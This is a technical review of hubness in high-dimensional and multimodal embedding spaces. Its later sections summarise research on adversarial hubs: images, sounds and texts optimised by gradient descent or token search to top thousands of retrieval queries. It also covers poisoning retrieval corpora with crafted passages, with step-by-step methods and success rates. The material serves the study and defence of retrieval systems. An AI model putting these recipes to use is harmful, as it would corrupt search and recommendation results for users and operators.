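Suppose every point has $d$ coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Take a point $x$ with squared norm $r^2$ and a random other point $Y$. By the identity in the first section, the average squared distance from $x$ to the others is its squared distance to their mean plus their spread:

$$E\|x-Y\|^2=r^2+d$$

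The mean is at zero, and the spread is $d$ because each squared coordinate averages 1. Points with a small $r^2$ lie near the centre, so they are closer on average to the other points.

In 100 dimensions, the mean squared norm is 100, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. A point two standard deviations below the mean has a squared norm of about 72. Its average squared distance to the others is about 172, compared with 200 for a typical point.

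In three dimensions, even a lead larger than 14% would be useless. A typical query's average squared distance to the other points is 6, but with 10,000 points, its fifth-nearest neighbour is at a squared distance of only about 0.04. A point has to be very close to the query to be in its top five, and being near the centre does not help with that.

In 100 dimensions, points are rarely very close to each other. The fifth-nearest of 10,000 points is at a squared distance of roughly 128 from a typical query, not so far below the average of 200. The central point is among the five nearest if its squared distance is at least 44 below its own average, while a typical point's has to be at least 72 below. A rough calculation from the spread of random directions suggests that the central point appears among the five nearest neighbours of such queries about 40 times as often as a typical point.

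Among the Gaussian points, the rank correlation between $N_5$ and distance from the centre was −0.05 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100, which is consistent with this account. Geometry also directly limits the size of hubs when there are few dimensions. In three dimensions, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most 11 others, but this limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

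Real data usually form clusters, and Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tend to lie near the centre of their own cluster. They also found that hubness depends on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to preserve the distances between points. One dataset had 216 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of about 8, and its skewness was only 0.8. Shuffling the values within each coordinate, which destroys the relations between coordinates, raised the skewness to 5.5. An embedding with 1,024 numbers may therefore produce far less hubness than 1,024 independent coordinates would.

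### The same effect with cosines

Embeddings of length 1 all have the same norm, so being central has to mean something else. Let $m$ be the mean of the query embeddings. The score of an item $z$ for a query $q$ splits into two parts:

$$q\cdot z=m\cdot z+(q-m)\cdot z$$

The first part is the item's average cosine with all the queries, and it adds the same amount to the item's score for every query. The second part depends on the query and averages to zero over all of them. Lin and colleagues measure an item's centrality by its average cosine with samples from the other modality.

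For example, suppose photograph A has a bonus of 0.24 and photograph B has a bonus of 0.18. A user types a description of B, which adds 0.05 to B's score and nothing to A's. A still ranks above B, by 0.24 to 0.23. B ranks above A only if a query adds over 0.06 more to B's score than to A's.

If $m$ is zero, no item has a bonus. This explains an exception that Radovanović and colleagues reported in *Hubs in Space*, where Gaussian points compared by cosine did not produce hubs. Those points are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, so $m$ is zero.

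Real embeddings are spread less evenly. Liang and colleagues encoded captions with CLIP and found that the mean embedding had length 0.71, out of a possible 1. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang found that sentence-embedding models add nearly the same vector to every sentence. Removing that direction improved classification on a large benchmark, with a clear gain for 29 of 38 models. A large $m$ magnifies any differences in how far items lean towards it, but it does not produce hubs by itself, since every item could have the same bonus.

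### Is high dimension really to blame?

Radovanović and colleagues describe hubness as an inherent property of high-dimensional data under widely used assumptions. Low and colleagues disagree in a 2013 paper, *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?*, which attributes hubness to edges and uneven density in the data rather than to the number of dimensions. The documentation of rnndescent, a software package for finding nearest neighbours, describes hubness as a possibly intrinsic problem of high-dimensional data but also cites the 2013 paper as a dissenting view.

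*Hubs in Space* itself offers good support for the dissent. If points are scattered evenly through unlimited space, no position is more central than any other, and hubs do not appear in any number of dimensions. Tomašev and Mladenić likewise note that high-dimensional data without boundaries need not have hubs, though they add that such data are rare in practice.

But dimension does matter when the data have a boundary. Radovanović and colleagues considered a cube cut out of such an endless scatter of points. As the number of dimensions grows, the probability that a point's nearest neighbour lies outside the cube approaches 1. If the points outside are removed, nearly every point inside has a new nearest neighbour, and points nearer the centre are more likely to be that neighbour.

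The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. Hubs need a centre or a difference in density, and high dimension makes the advantage of a central position much larger. (Some authors also list asymmetric neighbour relations as a cause, as *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) does. An item can be the nearest neighbour of thousands of queries while having only one nearest neighbour itself, but this seems closer to a description of hubness than an explanation.)

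### Why searching across modalities makes it worse

When a user searches photographs with a photograph, the query comes from the same region of the embedding space as the gallery and may have close matches on every side. When the user searches with text, the modality gap puts all queries to one side of the gallery. Photographs on the near edge are closer to most queries than those on the far edge, which are at a disadvantage in almost every search.

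Let $m_T$ be the mean of the text queries and $m_I$ the mean of the image embeddings. A photograph's bonus is

$$m_T\cdot z=m_T\cdot m_I+m_T\cdot(z-m_I)$$

The first term is the same for every photograph, so the average gap does not affect the ranking, as the first section explained. The second term does affect it, because it measures how far each photograph's embedding lies towards the text side, for reasons that may have little to do with the photograph's subject.

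These differences matter more when true matches are weak. In ImageBind, an image's cosine similarity to its own label is on average only 0.2 higher than to a random label, so a difference in bonus of a few hundredths can decide the ranking in many close cases. Matches between two similar photographs can score close to 1, so the bonus matters less. This argument rests on geometry, and a fair test would compare the skewness of cross-modal and image-to-image search in the same model.

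Hubness across modalities is common. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found it throughout the leading systems for searching videos with text, and the 2025 paper on Sinkhorn normalisation still describes it as unresolved.

### Closing the gap can create new hubs

If the modality gap makes hubness worse, moving the image and text embeddings closer together might reduce it. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, tested this on CLIP with ten image-classification datasets. They replaced each image embedding $x$ by $x-\alpha g$ and each class-name embedding $t_c$ by $t_c+\alpha g$, where $g=m_I-m_T$ is the difference between the mean image and text embeddings. Setting α = 0.5 makes the two means equal before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1.

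A small correction often helped, but a large one reduced accuracy because a few class names attracted too many images. Sato and colleagues call this prediction-level hubness. At the worst setting, the correction caused CLIP to mislabel 33,804 images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 1,556 at the best setting. The five most common wrong labels in each dataset accounted for an average of 67% of these errors at the worst setting and 39% at the best.

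The cause is visible in the scores. Before rescaling, the only new term that differs between classes is $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$. Adding it to the original bonus, $m_I\cdot t_c$, gives

$$(m_I-\alpha g)\cdot t_c$$

At α = 0.5, this equals $\tfrac12(m_I+m_T)\cdot t_c$. The correction therefore gives every class a new bonus instead of removing the old one, and class names close to the centre of the texts now benefit more. Across the ten datasets, the change predicted from $g$ had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images each class received. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the predicted change from the scores, the predictions became less concentrated, and accuracy partly recovered in most datasets.

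Other ways of closing the gap do less damage. CLIPRefine, which trains the model further, kept predictions much more balanced in the same study. Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, reduced the distance between the two means by 97% to 99% and matched or exceeded standard retrieval. Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification. Their formula also applies to a fixed gallery, but they did not measure how often each item appears in search results.

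### When texts and images share a gallery

The average gap no longer cancels when a gallery contains both texts and images. For a written query, it adds one offset to the score of every text and another to the score of every image, and the difference between these offsets can outweigh relevance. Ordinary contrastive training does not correct this if it compares each query with candidates of only one modality, because adding the same constant to all the candidates' scores leaves the loss unchanged.

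Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, measured the effect on charts, slides and scanned documents. They first searched the original images, then a mixed gallery that combined all six of their datasets. The scores below are averages of NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards placing relevant items near the top of the first ten results:

| Model | Images only | Mixed gallery |
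|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, with a correction for the gap | 47.9 | 36.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 40.9 | 3.8 |
| Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small | 77.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 |

Some of the decline must come from the larger gallery. But the two CLIP rows use the same galleries, and the correction nearly quadrupled the score on the mixed gallery while barely changing the score on images alone. In another test, Sun and colleagues added equal numbers of irrelevant Wikipedia texts and images to an image gallery. The images did little harm, while the texts caused a sharp drop.

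Sun and colleagues also compared each query's relevant image with a misleading text on the slides. The text scored higher for most queries on all three models they examined in detail, including both sizes of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which use a single network for text and images. Sharing a network evidently does not guarantee that text and image scores are comparable. A text that outranks relevant images for most queries is behaving like a hub, although the study did not count k-occurrences.

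### What subtracting the mean reveals

Subtracting each modality's mean from its embeddings, or mean-centring, is a simple way to check whether a standing bonus is distorting a ranking. The new score is

$$(q-m_T)\cdot(z-m_I)=q\cdot z-m_T\cdot z-q\cdot m_I+m_T\cdot m_I$$

For a given query, the last two terms are the same for every item. The ranking therefore depends on the original score minus the item's bonus. If search improves, the bonus was probably favouring the wrong items. (Rescaling the centred embeddings to length 1, as many systems do, makes this only approximate.)

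Lee (2026), in *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval*, applied this check to five open models that write out a chain of reasoning before producing an embedding. Reasoning significantly improved results for three of the models before centring but for only two afterwards, and centring removed much of the gain. Centring helped most on video and on tasks outside the training data, where a shared offset favoured frequent candidates over the correct ones, as a standing bonus would. This effect was still present in models in December 2026.

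Centring does not improve every model. *TowerBridge* (2026), a study of models with separate image and text encoders, centred the embeddings and then removed one or more of the directions in which they varied most. Every version of this procedure lowered retrieval scores on COCO photographs for every model tested. Removing those directions as well makes it hard to tell how much of the harm came from centring. Some loss from centring would not be surprising, because a photograph that is relevant to many queries also has a high average cosine with them, and centring removes that deserved advantage along with the undeserved ones.

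## Images and sounds altered to top thousands of searches

A natural hub ranks highly by chance, because its embedding happens to be closer than most to the average query. An attacker can deliberately give almost any image or sound such an embedding. An adversarial hub is an item that an attacker has altered to become a hub. It is universal if the attacker targets all queries, and concept-specific if the attacker targets queries on one subject.

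A universal hub is harder to make than an illusion. An illusion, such as a picture of a dog altered to match "a photo of a church", only has to come up in searches for churches. A universal hub has to come up in searches for both churches and pizzas, and no embedding can be very close to both.

Most attackers want people to see something, such as an advertisement or a false news picture, so they keep the change small. An attacker who only wants to make a search engine useless can ignore the perturbation budget. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, call the first kind of hub rational and the second reckless. Their experiments, which provide most of the evidence on adversarial hubs, use only rational ones. Either kind is easiest to plant where users upload the items being searched, as on social media and shopping sites.

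### Copying a natural hub

*On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval* (Prinz, Flexer and Widmer, 2021) describes the earliest of these attacks, on the recommender of FM4 Soundpark, a music site that accepts songs from its users. For each song, the recommender lists the five others that sound most similar. It fits a Gaussian distribution to 20 features of each song's sound spectrum and compares the distributions, without using a neural encoder. Of the 15,750 songs, 5,631 appeared in no list. Another 644 were hubs, which Prinz and colleagues defined as songs in more than 25 lists, five times the average.

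To promote a song, the researchers found the hub already most similar to it. They then altered the song's sound wave in up to 500 rounds to bring its distribution closer to the hub's, while penalizing larger changes. This turned 6,381 of the other 15,106 songs into hubs, each appearing in 48.5 lists on average. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 39 decibels. At that level, the change is often inaudible or sounds like faint, high-pitched noise in quiet passages.

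In *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Hoedt and colleagues (2022) proposed a defence against the same threat, using a form of the score correction that a later section covers. Zhang, Suya and colleagues object that this kind of attack does not suit modern neural encoders and requires the attacker to already know some natural hubs.

The need for a natural hub is probably the more serious limit. Gradient descent also works on neural encoders, but an attacker who imitates a natural hub can expect only roughly the same reach. When Prinz and colleagues counted only songs in more than 125 lists as hubs, the attack succeeded for 14% of the catalogue, and those songs appeared in an average of 183 lists, or about 1% of all the lists on the site.

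### Aiming at the average query

Zhang, Suya and colleagues need no existing hub, because they work out the best position from the queries themselves:

1. Collect a small sample of likely queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$. Most of their experiments use 100.
2. Encode the queries, scale each embedding to length 1, and take the average:

$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g(q_i)}{\|g(q_i)\|}$$

3. Choose any image or sound $x$ to promote, and run projected gradient descent on the loss $-\cos(f(x+\delta),\,c)$ without exceeding the budget.
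4. Add the altered item to the gallery.

The attack ran for 1,000 rounds, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 for images and 0.05 for sounds. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but doesn't need to know what is in the gallery, because only the queries determine $c$.

Replacing the 100 targets with one works as well for achieving a high average, because moving towards $c$ raises the average over the whole sample, as the first section showed. Each round also needs only one comparison. But the attacker's real aim is to rank first in as many searches as possible, and an item can raise its average without winning any new searches by moving closer to queries for which it already ranks first.

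The method suits images and sounds because their values, unlike words, can change in tiny steps. Texts can be hubs too. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) found a single text that scores as high as human-written captions for many images. The next section explains how attackers find such texts.

### Why one image can outrank thousands of true matches

Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured these average cosines in ImageBind:

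| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| An image and a random caption | 0.014 |
| Two random captions | 0.219 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The altered image and the captions | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and the captions | 0.454 |

The figure for the centre is close to 0.47, the value expected from the geometry, which is the square root of the average cosine between two captions. Images match their own captions so weakly that a typical caption is closer to the centre of the captions than to its own photograph.

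The altered image ends up about 30 degrees from the centre of the captions. Its average cosine with the captions is its cosine with the centre multiplied by 0.454, so its cosine with the centre must be about 0.86. Its average score is still 0.08 higher than that of a true pair.

This lead does not guarantee first place in any particular search, because the hub has to outrank every other image in the gallery, and some captions have a very close match. In the main test on ImageBind, the hub came first for 85.1% of the captions and the right photograph for 10.9%. The hub mostly failed where ImageBind had found a good match, as the right photograph came first in 73% of the searches in which the hub did not, compared with 48% of all searches before the attack.

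### Text searches for images and sounds

The main test used 5,000 MSCOCO photographs as the gallery and their 25,000 captions as queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues made 100 hubs for each encoder, starting from random photographs, and added them to the gallery one at a time. The table gives averages over the 100 hubs:

| Encoder | Right image first, before | Right image first, with hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
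|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

The attack worked least well on AudioCLIP, but AudioCLIP was also the worst at finding the right image before the attack. The success of its hubs had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, compared with 3 for ImageBind, so an attacker who made several hubs and kept the best could expect to beat the average.

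Natural hubs top far fewer searches than adversarial ones. With 25,000 queries and 5,000 photographs, the average photograph comes first for five queries. ImageBind's strongest natural hub came first for 102, and the adversarial hub came first for 21,136.

A single hub takes only one place in each list of results, so it does the most damage to programs that use only the top result and much less to people who look further down. With the hub in ImageBind's gallery, the right photograph was among the first ten results for 79.8% of the captions, down from 81.0%, and its median rank went from 2 to 2.9. An attacker could upload ten hubs, which would probably fill most of the first page in most searches, though Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested only single hubs.

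Sounds are somewhat harder to turn into hubs. In a gallery of 816 recordings from AudioCaps, altered recordings came first for 52% of captions on ImageBind and 58% on AudioCLIP, and were in the top ten for 81% and 86%. The rates on ImageBind are well below those for photographs, even though each hub had far fewer items to outrank. The encoders were also much worse at retrieving sounds to begin with. ImageBind put the right recording first for only 10.6% of captions before the attack and 7.3% after it.

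### Searching images with images

The attack was much weaker when the queries were images too. This test used photographs from CUB-200-2011, a collection covering 200 bird species. The gallery had one photograph of each species, and the other 5,724 were queries:

| Encoder | Right species first, before | Hub first | Hub in top five | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 59.2% | 5.5% | 62.2% | 87.7% |
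| OpenCLIP ViT | 59.5% | 4.1% | 61.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 12.1% | 13.3% | 44.8% | 66.7% |

An item ranked at random would come first in 0.5% of searches and reach the top ten in 5%. The adversarial hubs did far better, but rarely displaced the best match on the two encoders that were good at recognising birds. Natural hubs came closest to the adversarial hub on OpenCLIP ViT, where the adversarial hub still came first 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural one.

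Zhang, Suya and colleagues suggest that image search resists hubs because embeddings cluster by modality. In ImageBind, the average cosine is 0.292 between two random images and 0.014 between an image and a random caption. By the square-root rule, the centre of a large set of images would have an average cosine of about 0.54 with them. That is less than twice the average for an ordinary image, whereas in text search the altered image scored 28 times as high as an ordinary one. True matches also score higher in image search than in text search, so a score high enough to rank first in a text search may be too low in an image search.

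The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the image test also used a smaller gallery that contained only birds. An ordinary bird photograph is already near the centre of 5,724 other bird photographs, so being central gives an attacker less of an advantage than it would in a mixed collection.

### How many queries and how large a change

On ImageBind, success levelled off at about 85% once the sample reached 100 queries, only 0.4% of the 25,000 captions in the test. The arithmetic of averages shows why such a small sample is enough. Let ρ be the average cosine between two different queries. The centre of $n$ random queries has a squared length of about $\rho+(1-\rho)/n$, and its dot product with a new query averages ρ. Its average cosine with new queries is therefore about

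$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}}$$

With ρ = 0.219, this gives 0.22 for one query, 0.40 for ten, 0.46 for 100 and 0.47 for 1,000. Most of the gain comes from the first ten queries, and by 100 the differences between queries have largely cancelled out.

The choice of centre matters little as long as it is an average. Averaging the queries without outliers gave an R@1 of 84.0%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the queries, gave 85.3%. But when Zhang, Suya and colleagues aimed the hub at the medoid, the most central of the actual queries, R@1 was only 11.8%. A real query has its own content, which pulls the hub away from most other queries.

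Larger changes to the image helped up to a point:

| Budget | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8% | 96.4% |
| 16/255 | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| 32/255 | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| 64/255 | 91.5% | 99.5% |

A larger perturbation lets the attacker move an item closer to the centre, but even an item exactly at the centre would rank below a photograph that closely matches the query. Increasing the perturbation beyond 16/255 mostly makes it easier to see.

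### Guessing what people will search for

In the tests so far, the attacker's 100 queries came from the same set of captions as the test queries. A real attacker may have to guess. Zhang, Suya and colleagues therefore made universal hubs from the captions of other datasets and tested them on the MSCOCO captions:

| Source of the attacker's queries | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 85.1% | 99.0% |
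| MSR-VTT (descriptions of videos) | 35.8% | 76.8% |
| AudioCaps (descriptions of sounds) | 10.6% | 41.9% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8% | 23.0% |

Knowing roughly what users write about clearly matters. Video captions describe everyday objects and scenes, as MSCOCO captions do, while the bird dataset covers one narrow subject. But even 4.8% means ranking first in about 1,200 searches, nearly 12 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

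All of these datasets use captions in place of real searches. People often type only a word or two, or ask for something that would never be in a caption. If real queries are more varied than captions, each will be further from their centre, and universal hubs will perform worse than the main results suggest.

### Hubs for one subject

An advertiser may prefer to appear only in relevant searches, and a hub that turns up everywhere is also easier to notice. To make a concept-specific hub, the attacker averages only queries on the chosen subject. In tests on ImageBind, Zhang, Suya and colleagues defined a subject in two ways. One was by a word, such as "cars", using 100 words that ChatGPT had picked from the captions. The other was by a cluster, using an algorithm that sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings. A cluster can include both "mountain hiking" and "camping",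 which have no word in common.

| Hub | First, targeted queries | Top ten, targeted queries | First, other queries | Top ten, other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The hubs started from random photographs, so the attack did not need an image that already suited the subject. Clusters are easier targets than captions that share a word. A cluster groups similar embeddings, so its centre is close to all of them, whereas captions with the word "cars" can describe a traffic jam or a toy on a carpet.

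The perfect score for clusters warrants some caution because the researchers seem to have tested the hub on the same queries that were in the attacker's sample, at least for words, where the sample included every caption containing the word. Clusters also average only 25 captions, and MSCOCO has five captions for each photograph, so some clusters may describe only a handful of pictures.

Cluster hubs were not very specific either. The average one came first for 8.6% of nearly 25,000 unrelated queries, or about 2,100 searches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues describe this as a modest trade-off, but it is about 85 times the number of queries in the hub's target and about 20 times the number for which the strongest natural hub came first. An operator who counted how often each item came first could easily notice such a hub.

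A harder test used other datasets' captions to make the concept-specific hubs. The researchers tested each hub only on MSCOCO captions with the same word or in the same cluster:

| Source of the attacker's queries | Word hub first | Cluster hub first |
|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| AudioCaps | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 | 18.2% | 71.6% |

These results are better evidence that the attack works on queries the attacker has not seen. The attacker still had some help, because the researchers clustered both datasets' captions together.

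Word hubs made from video captions ranked first for 67% of the targeted queries, while those made from the targeted queries themselves ranked first for only 29%. Knowing less about the queries cannot help an attacker, so the gap is probably due to the two tests using different words.

Word hubs intruded on far fewer unrelated searches than cluster hubs did. The opposite would be expected, because the more varied a set of queries is, the closer its centre tends to lie to the centre of all queries. The paper does not explain this, and it would be unwise to rely on the 0.2% as a measure of how little such a hub can affect unrelated searches.

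Concept-specific hubs matter for defence because the score corrections that stop universal hubs work much less well against them, as a later section describes.

### When the encoder is hidden

To test transfer, Zhang, Suya and colleagues used three of their four encoders as surrogates and the remaining one as the target. They also ran Square Attack, the random search from the section on hidden encoders, with 100,000 queries for each hub. The results are for universal hubs in text searches of MSCOCO photographs:

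| Target | Transfer, first | Transfer, top ten | Queries only, first | Queries only, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 23.4% |

Hubs transferred well between ImageBind and OpenCLIP ViT, whose image encoders are nearly or exactly the same. On the other two targets, transfer almost always failed, though the hubs' average median ranks of about 600 and 760 were better than the 2,500 expected by chance. The hubs had moved closer to the queries on the hidden encoders, but not close enough to outrank the best photographs.

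Zhang, Suya and colleagues conclude that transfer depends strongly on similar architecture. That cannot be the whole explanation, because AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP ResNet-50 also have similar architectures, and each was among the surrogates when the other was the target. About 90% of illusions transferred between these two encoders in the earlier experiments. The difference may be because the hub attack gave all three surrogates equal weight, so two thirds of the loss came from ImageBind and OpenCLIP ViT. A hub also has to outrank 5,000 photographs in thousands of different searches, while an illusion only has to rank first in one comparison between labels. An attacker probably needs a very close copy of the target encoder to make a universal hub by transfer.

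Concept-specific hubs also transferred from ImageBind to OpenCLIP. On OpenCLIP, word hubs ranked first for 26.1% of their targeted queries and cluster hubs for all of theirs. These rates were nearly the same as on ImageBind. Transfer between the other pairs of models was much weaker.

The query-only search worked far better than transfer on the two encoders that resisted transfer. Its R@1 of 0.7% on ImageBind is far below 85.1%, but it still means the hub ranked first for about 175 queries, more than the strongest natural hub did. Zhang, Suya and colleagues suggest starting the search from a transferred hub, as the hybrid attack on Titan did for illusions, but did not test this.

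They also attacked an example image-to-image search application from Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings. The application uses a version of CLIP that the attacker could not inspect. With OpenCLIP ViT as the only surrogate and the same bird photographs as before, the hub came first in 7.5% of searches and reached the top five in 31.7%. Random placement would give 0.5% and 2.5%. The right species came first almost as often as before, in 24.5% of searches instead of 25.4%.

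Hubs reached the top five in 61% of bird searches when the attacker had full access to OpenCLIP ViT, and in roughly half as many when the encoder was hidden. The test shows that a hub can work on software the attacker did not build. But the application comes from a tutorial and had a gallery of only 200 pictures, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial search engines.

### Encoders that resist universal hubs

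Some newer encoders seem much harder to attack in this way. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tried to make one image rank first for every question about a collection of 1,000 document pages. With a budget of 8/255 and full access, the image ranked first for 90% to 98% of new questions on a large version of CLIP. It never ranked first on GME, which is built from a vision-language model, or on ColPali, which stores many vectors for each page. It reached the top five for 13% to 19% of questions on GME and about 5% on ColPali.

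Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the modality gap. On a two-dimensional map of CLIP's embeddings, the questions form a separate cluster, and an image in the middle of it is close to all of them. On the maps for GME and ColPali, the questions are scattered among the pages, so no position is close to all of them. Two-dimensional maps only roughly preserve distances from a space with many more dimensions, but the explanation fits the arithmetic above, in which a hub needs tightly clustered queries and weak true matches.

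ColPali's scoring also protects it. Like OmniEVIE, ColPali adds up the best match for each part of a question, so a page has to contain something close to every part to score well. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match with an average over the page, the altered image came first for 25% of the questions.

The test used only about 20 questions, and each image also had to control a language model's answer, which may have made it a weaker hub. The two newer encoders, GME and ColPali, were vulnerable to narrower attacks. An image that targeted a single question ranked first for that question in 60% to 80% of attempts on GME and 40% to 60% on ColPali.

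## Hub texts and vectors planted in a database

An attacker with input access can only submit files, so to make an image or sound hub they need a real file whose embedding lies near the centre of the queries. People who upload files to a website normally have only this kind of access. An attacker with vector access can write embeddings directly into the search engine's database, so they can put a vector exactly where they want it and attach any text or picture to it.

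### Why text is harder to alter

Projected gradient descent changes pixel values a little at a time. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to replace whole tokens instead. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, which makes roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible texts of 23 tokens.

The gradient can still suggest which token replacements to try. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used it to attack text search. They grouped sample queries with k-means, which clusters nearby points, and made one passage for each group by swapping tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, found that a search engine may split the finished text into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose, which can ruin the attack. Their method discards texts that would be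 split differently.

### Finding a text that matches many images

Deguchi and colleagues looked for a single text close to as many photographs as possible:

1. They averaged the embeddings of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, just as the attack on image search averages queries.
2. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, then gave it the average image embedding. It wrote 4,096 candidate texts, and they kept the best one.
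3. They picked a random position in the text, tried every token in the vocabulary there, and kept the few best versions. They repeated this until no single replacement helped.

For one version of CLIP, the last step made 382 replacements and took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs. The finished text starts with "today color photo" and continues in gibberish. During the search, its embedding moved away from those of ordinary texts and towards the centre of the image embeddings.

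The method needs only the embeddings the encoder returns, not its weights. But trying every token 382 times means encoding at least 19 million texts, which would be slow and conspicuous through a commercial interface.

### One text against human captions

Researchers often rate captions with CLIPScore, which is 2.5 times the cosine between the caption and the image, with negative values counted as zero. Deguchi and colleagues found a separate hub text for each of ten encoders and compared it with captions written by people. The table shows five of the encoders. A win means that the hub text scored higher than the human caption for the same image:

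| Encoder | Human, MSCOCO | Hub text, MSCOCO | Hub wins, MSCOCO | Human, nocaps | Hub text, nocaps | Hub wins, nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 79% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 71% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 55% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 66% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 35% |
| DFN ViT-H/14-378 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 41% |
| AltCLIP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 52% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 52% |

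The hub text had a higher average than the human captions on all ten encoders for MSCOCO and on five of the ten for nocaps. The nocaps result is the better test because the search for the hub text used MSCOCO photographs.

These scores are high only relative to those of the human captions. A CLIPScore of 0.84 is a cosine similarity of 0.34, and the human captions average 0.30. As with image hubs, the attacker benefits because true pairs are weakly aligned.

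Measures of translation quality have the same weakness. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text* (2026), the same researchers found one text that scored 79.1 on the COMET measure when used as the translation of every sentence in an English-to-Japanese test. The translation model M2M100 scored lower when it translated each sentence.

### Adding the hub text to a caption search

Deguchi and colleagues also added the hub text to a gallery of captions and used photographs as queries. The table shows how often a correct caption came first:

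| Encoder | MSCOCO, before | MSCOCO, with hub text | Flickr30k, before | Flickr30k, with hub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5% | 44.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 57.0% | 52.4% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 64.7% | 59.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| DFN ViT-H/14-378 | 70.4% | 41.1% | 92.2% | 63.4% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% | 50.4% | 85.5% | 69.6% |

SigLIP 2, trained with a different loss, fell from 69.4% to 54.2% on MSCOCO. An added text can lower these figures only by ranking first, so the hub text must have come first in at least 6% of MSCOCO searches on CLIP ViT-B/32 and at least 29% on the DFN model. It probably did less damage than the image hubs, which came first for 85% of captions on ImageBind. To rank first, a hub text has to outscore all five of a photograph's own captions and thousands of others, not just a typical human caption.

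An attacker could also add many copies of the hub text to the gallery. With 1,000 copies, the share of correct captions among the first 1,000 results fell from 99.0% to 52.2% on CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 99.7% to 24.2% on the DFN model. On CLIP ViT-B/32, 1,000 copies of a random caption lowered it only to 98.6%.

All the copies have the same score, so a correct caption drops out of the first 1,000 whenever the hub text outranks it. The hub text must therefore have outranked about 47% of the correct captions on CLIP ViT-B/32, far fewer than the 79% in the captioning test. The paper does not explain the difference.

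### How close a text can get to an ideal vector

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much an attacker loses by having to write a real text. They added texts to a collection of 8.8 million passages and searched it with written queries, using nine encoders. Each added text began with the attacker's message and ended with 100 optimised tokens.

With ten texts aimed at one subject, such as Harry Potter, at least one reached the top ten for more than half of new queries on six of the nine encoders. The texts achieved most of the effect of ideal vectors planted in their place at the centres of the query groups. Using discrete tokens therefore made the attack require a lot of computation but did not weaken it much.

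Queries on all subjects were much harder to attack. A single text never reached the top ten, and on most encoders 100 texts reached it for only 5% to 20% of queries. The main reason is probably the variety of the queries. Text search also lacks the modality gap, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues likewise found search within one modality harder to attack.

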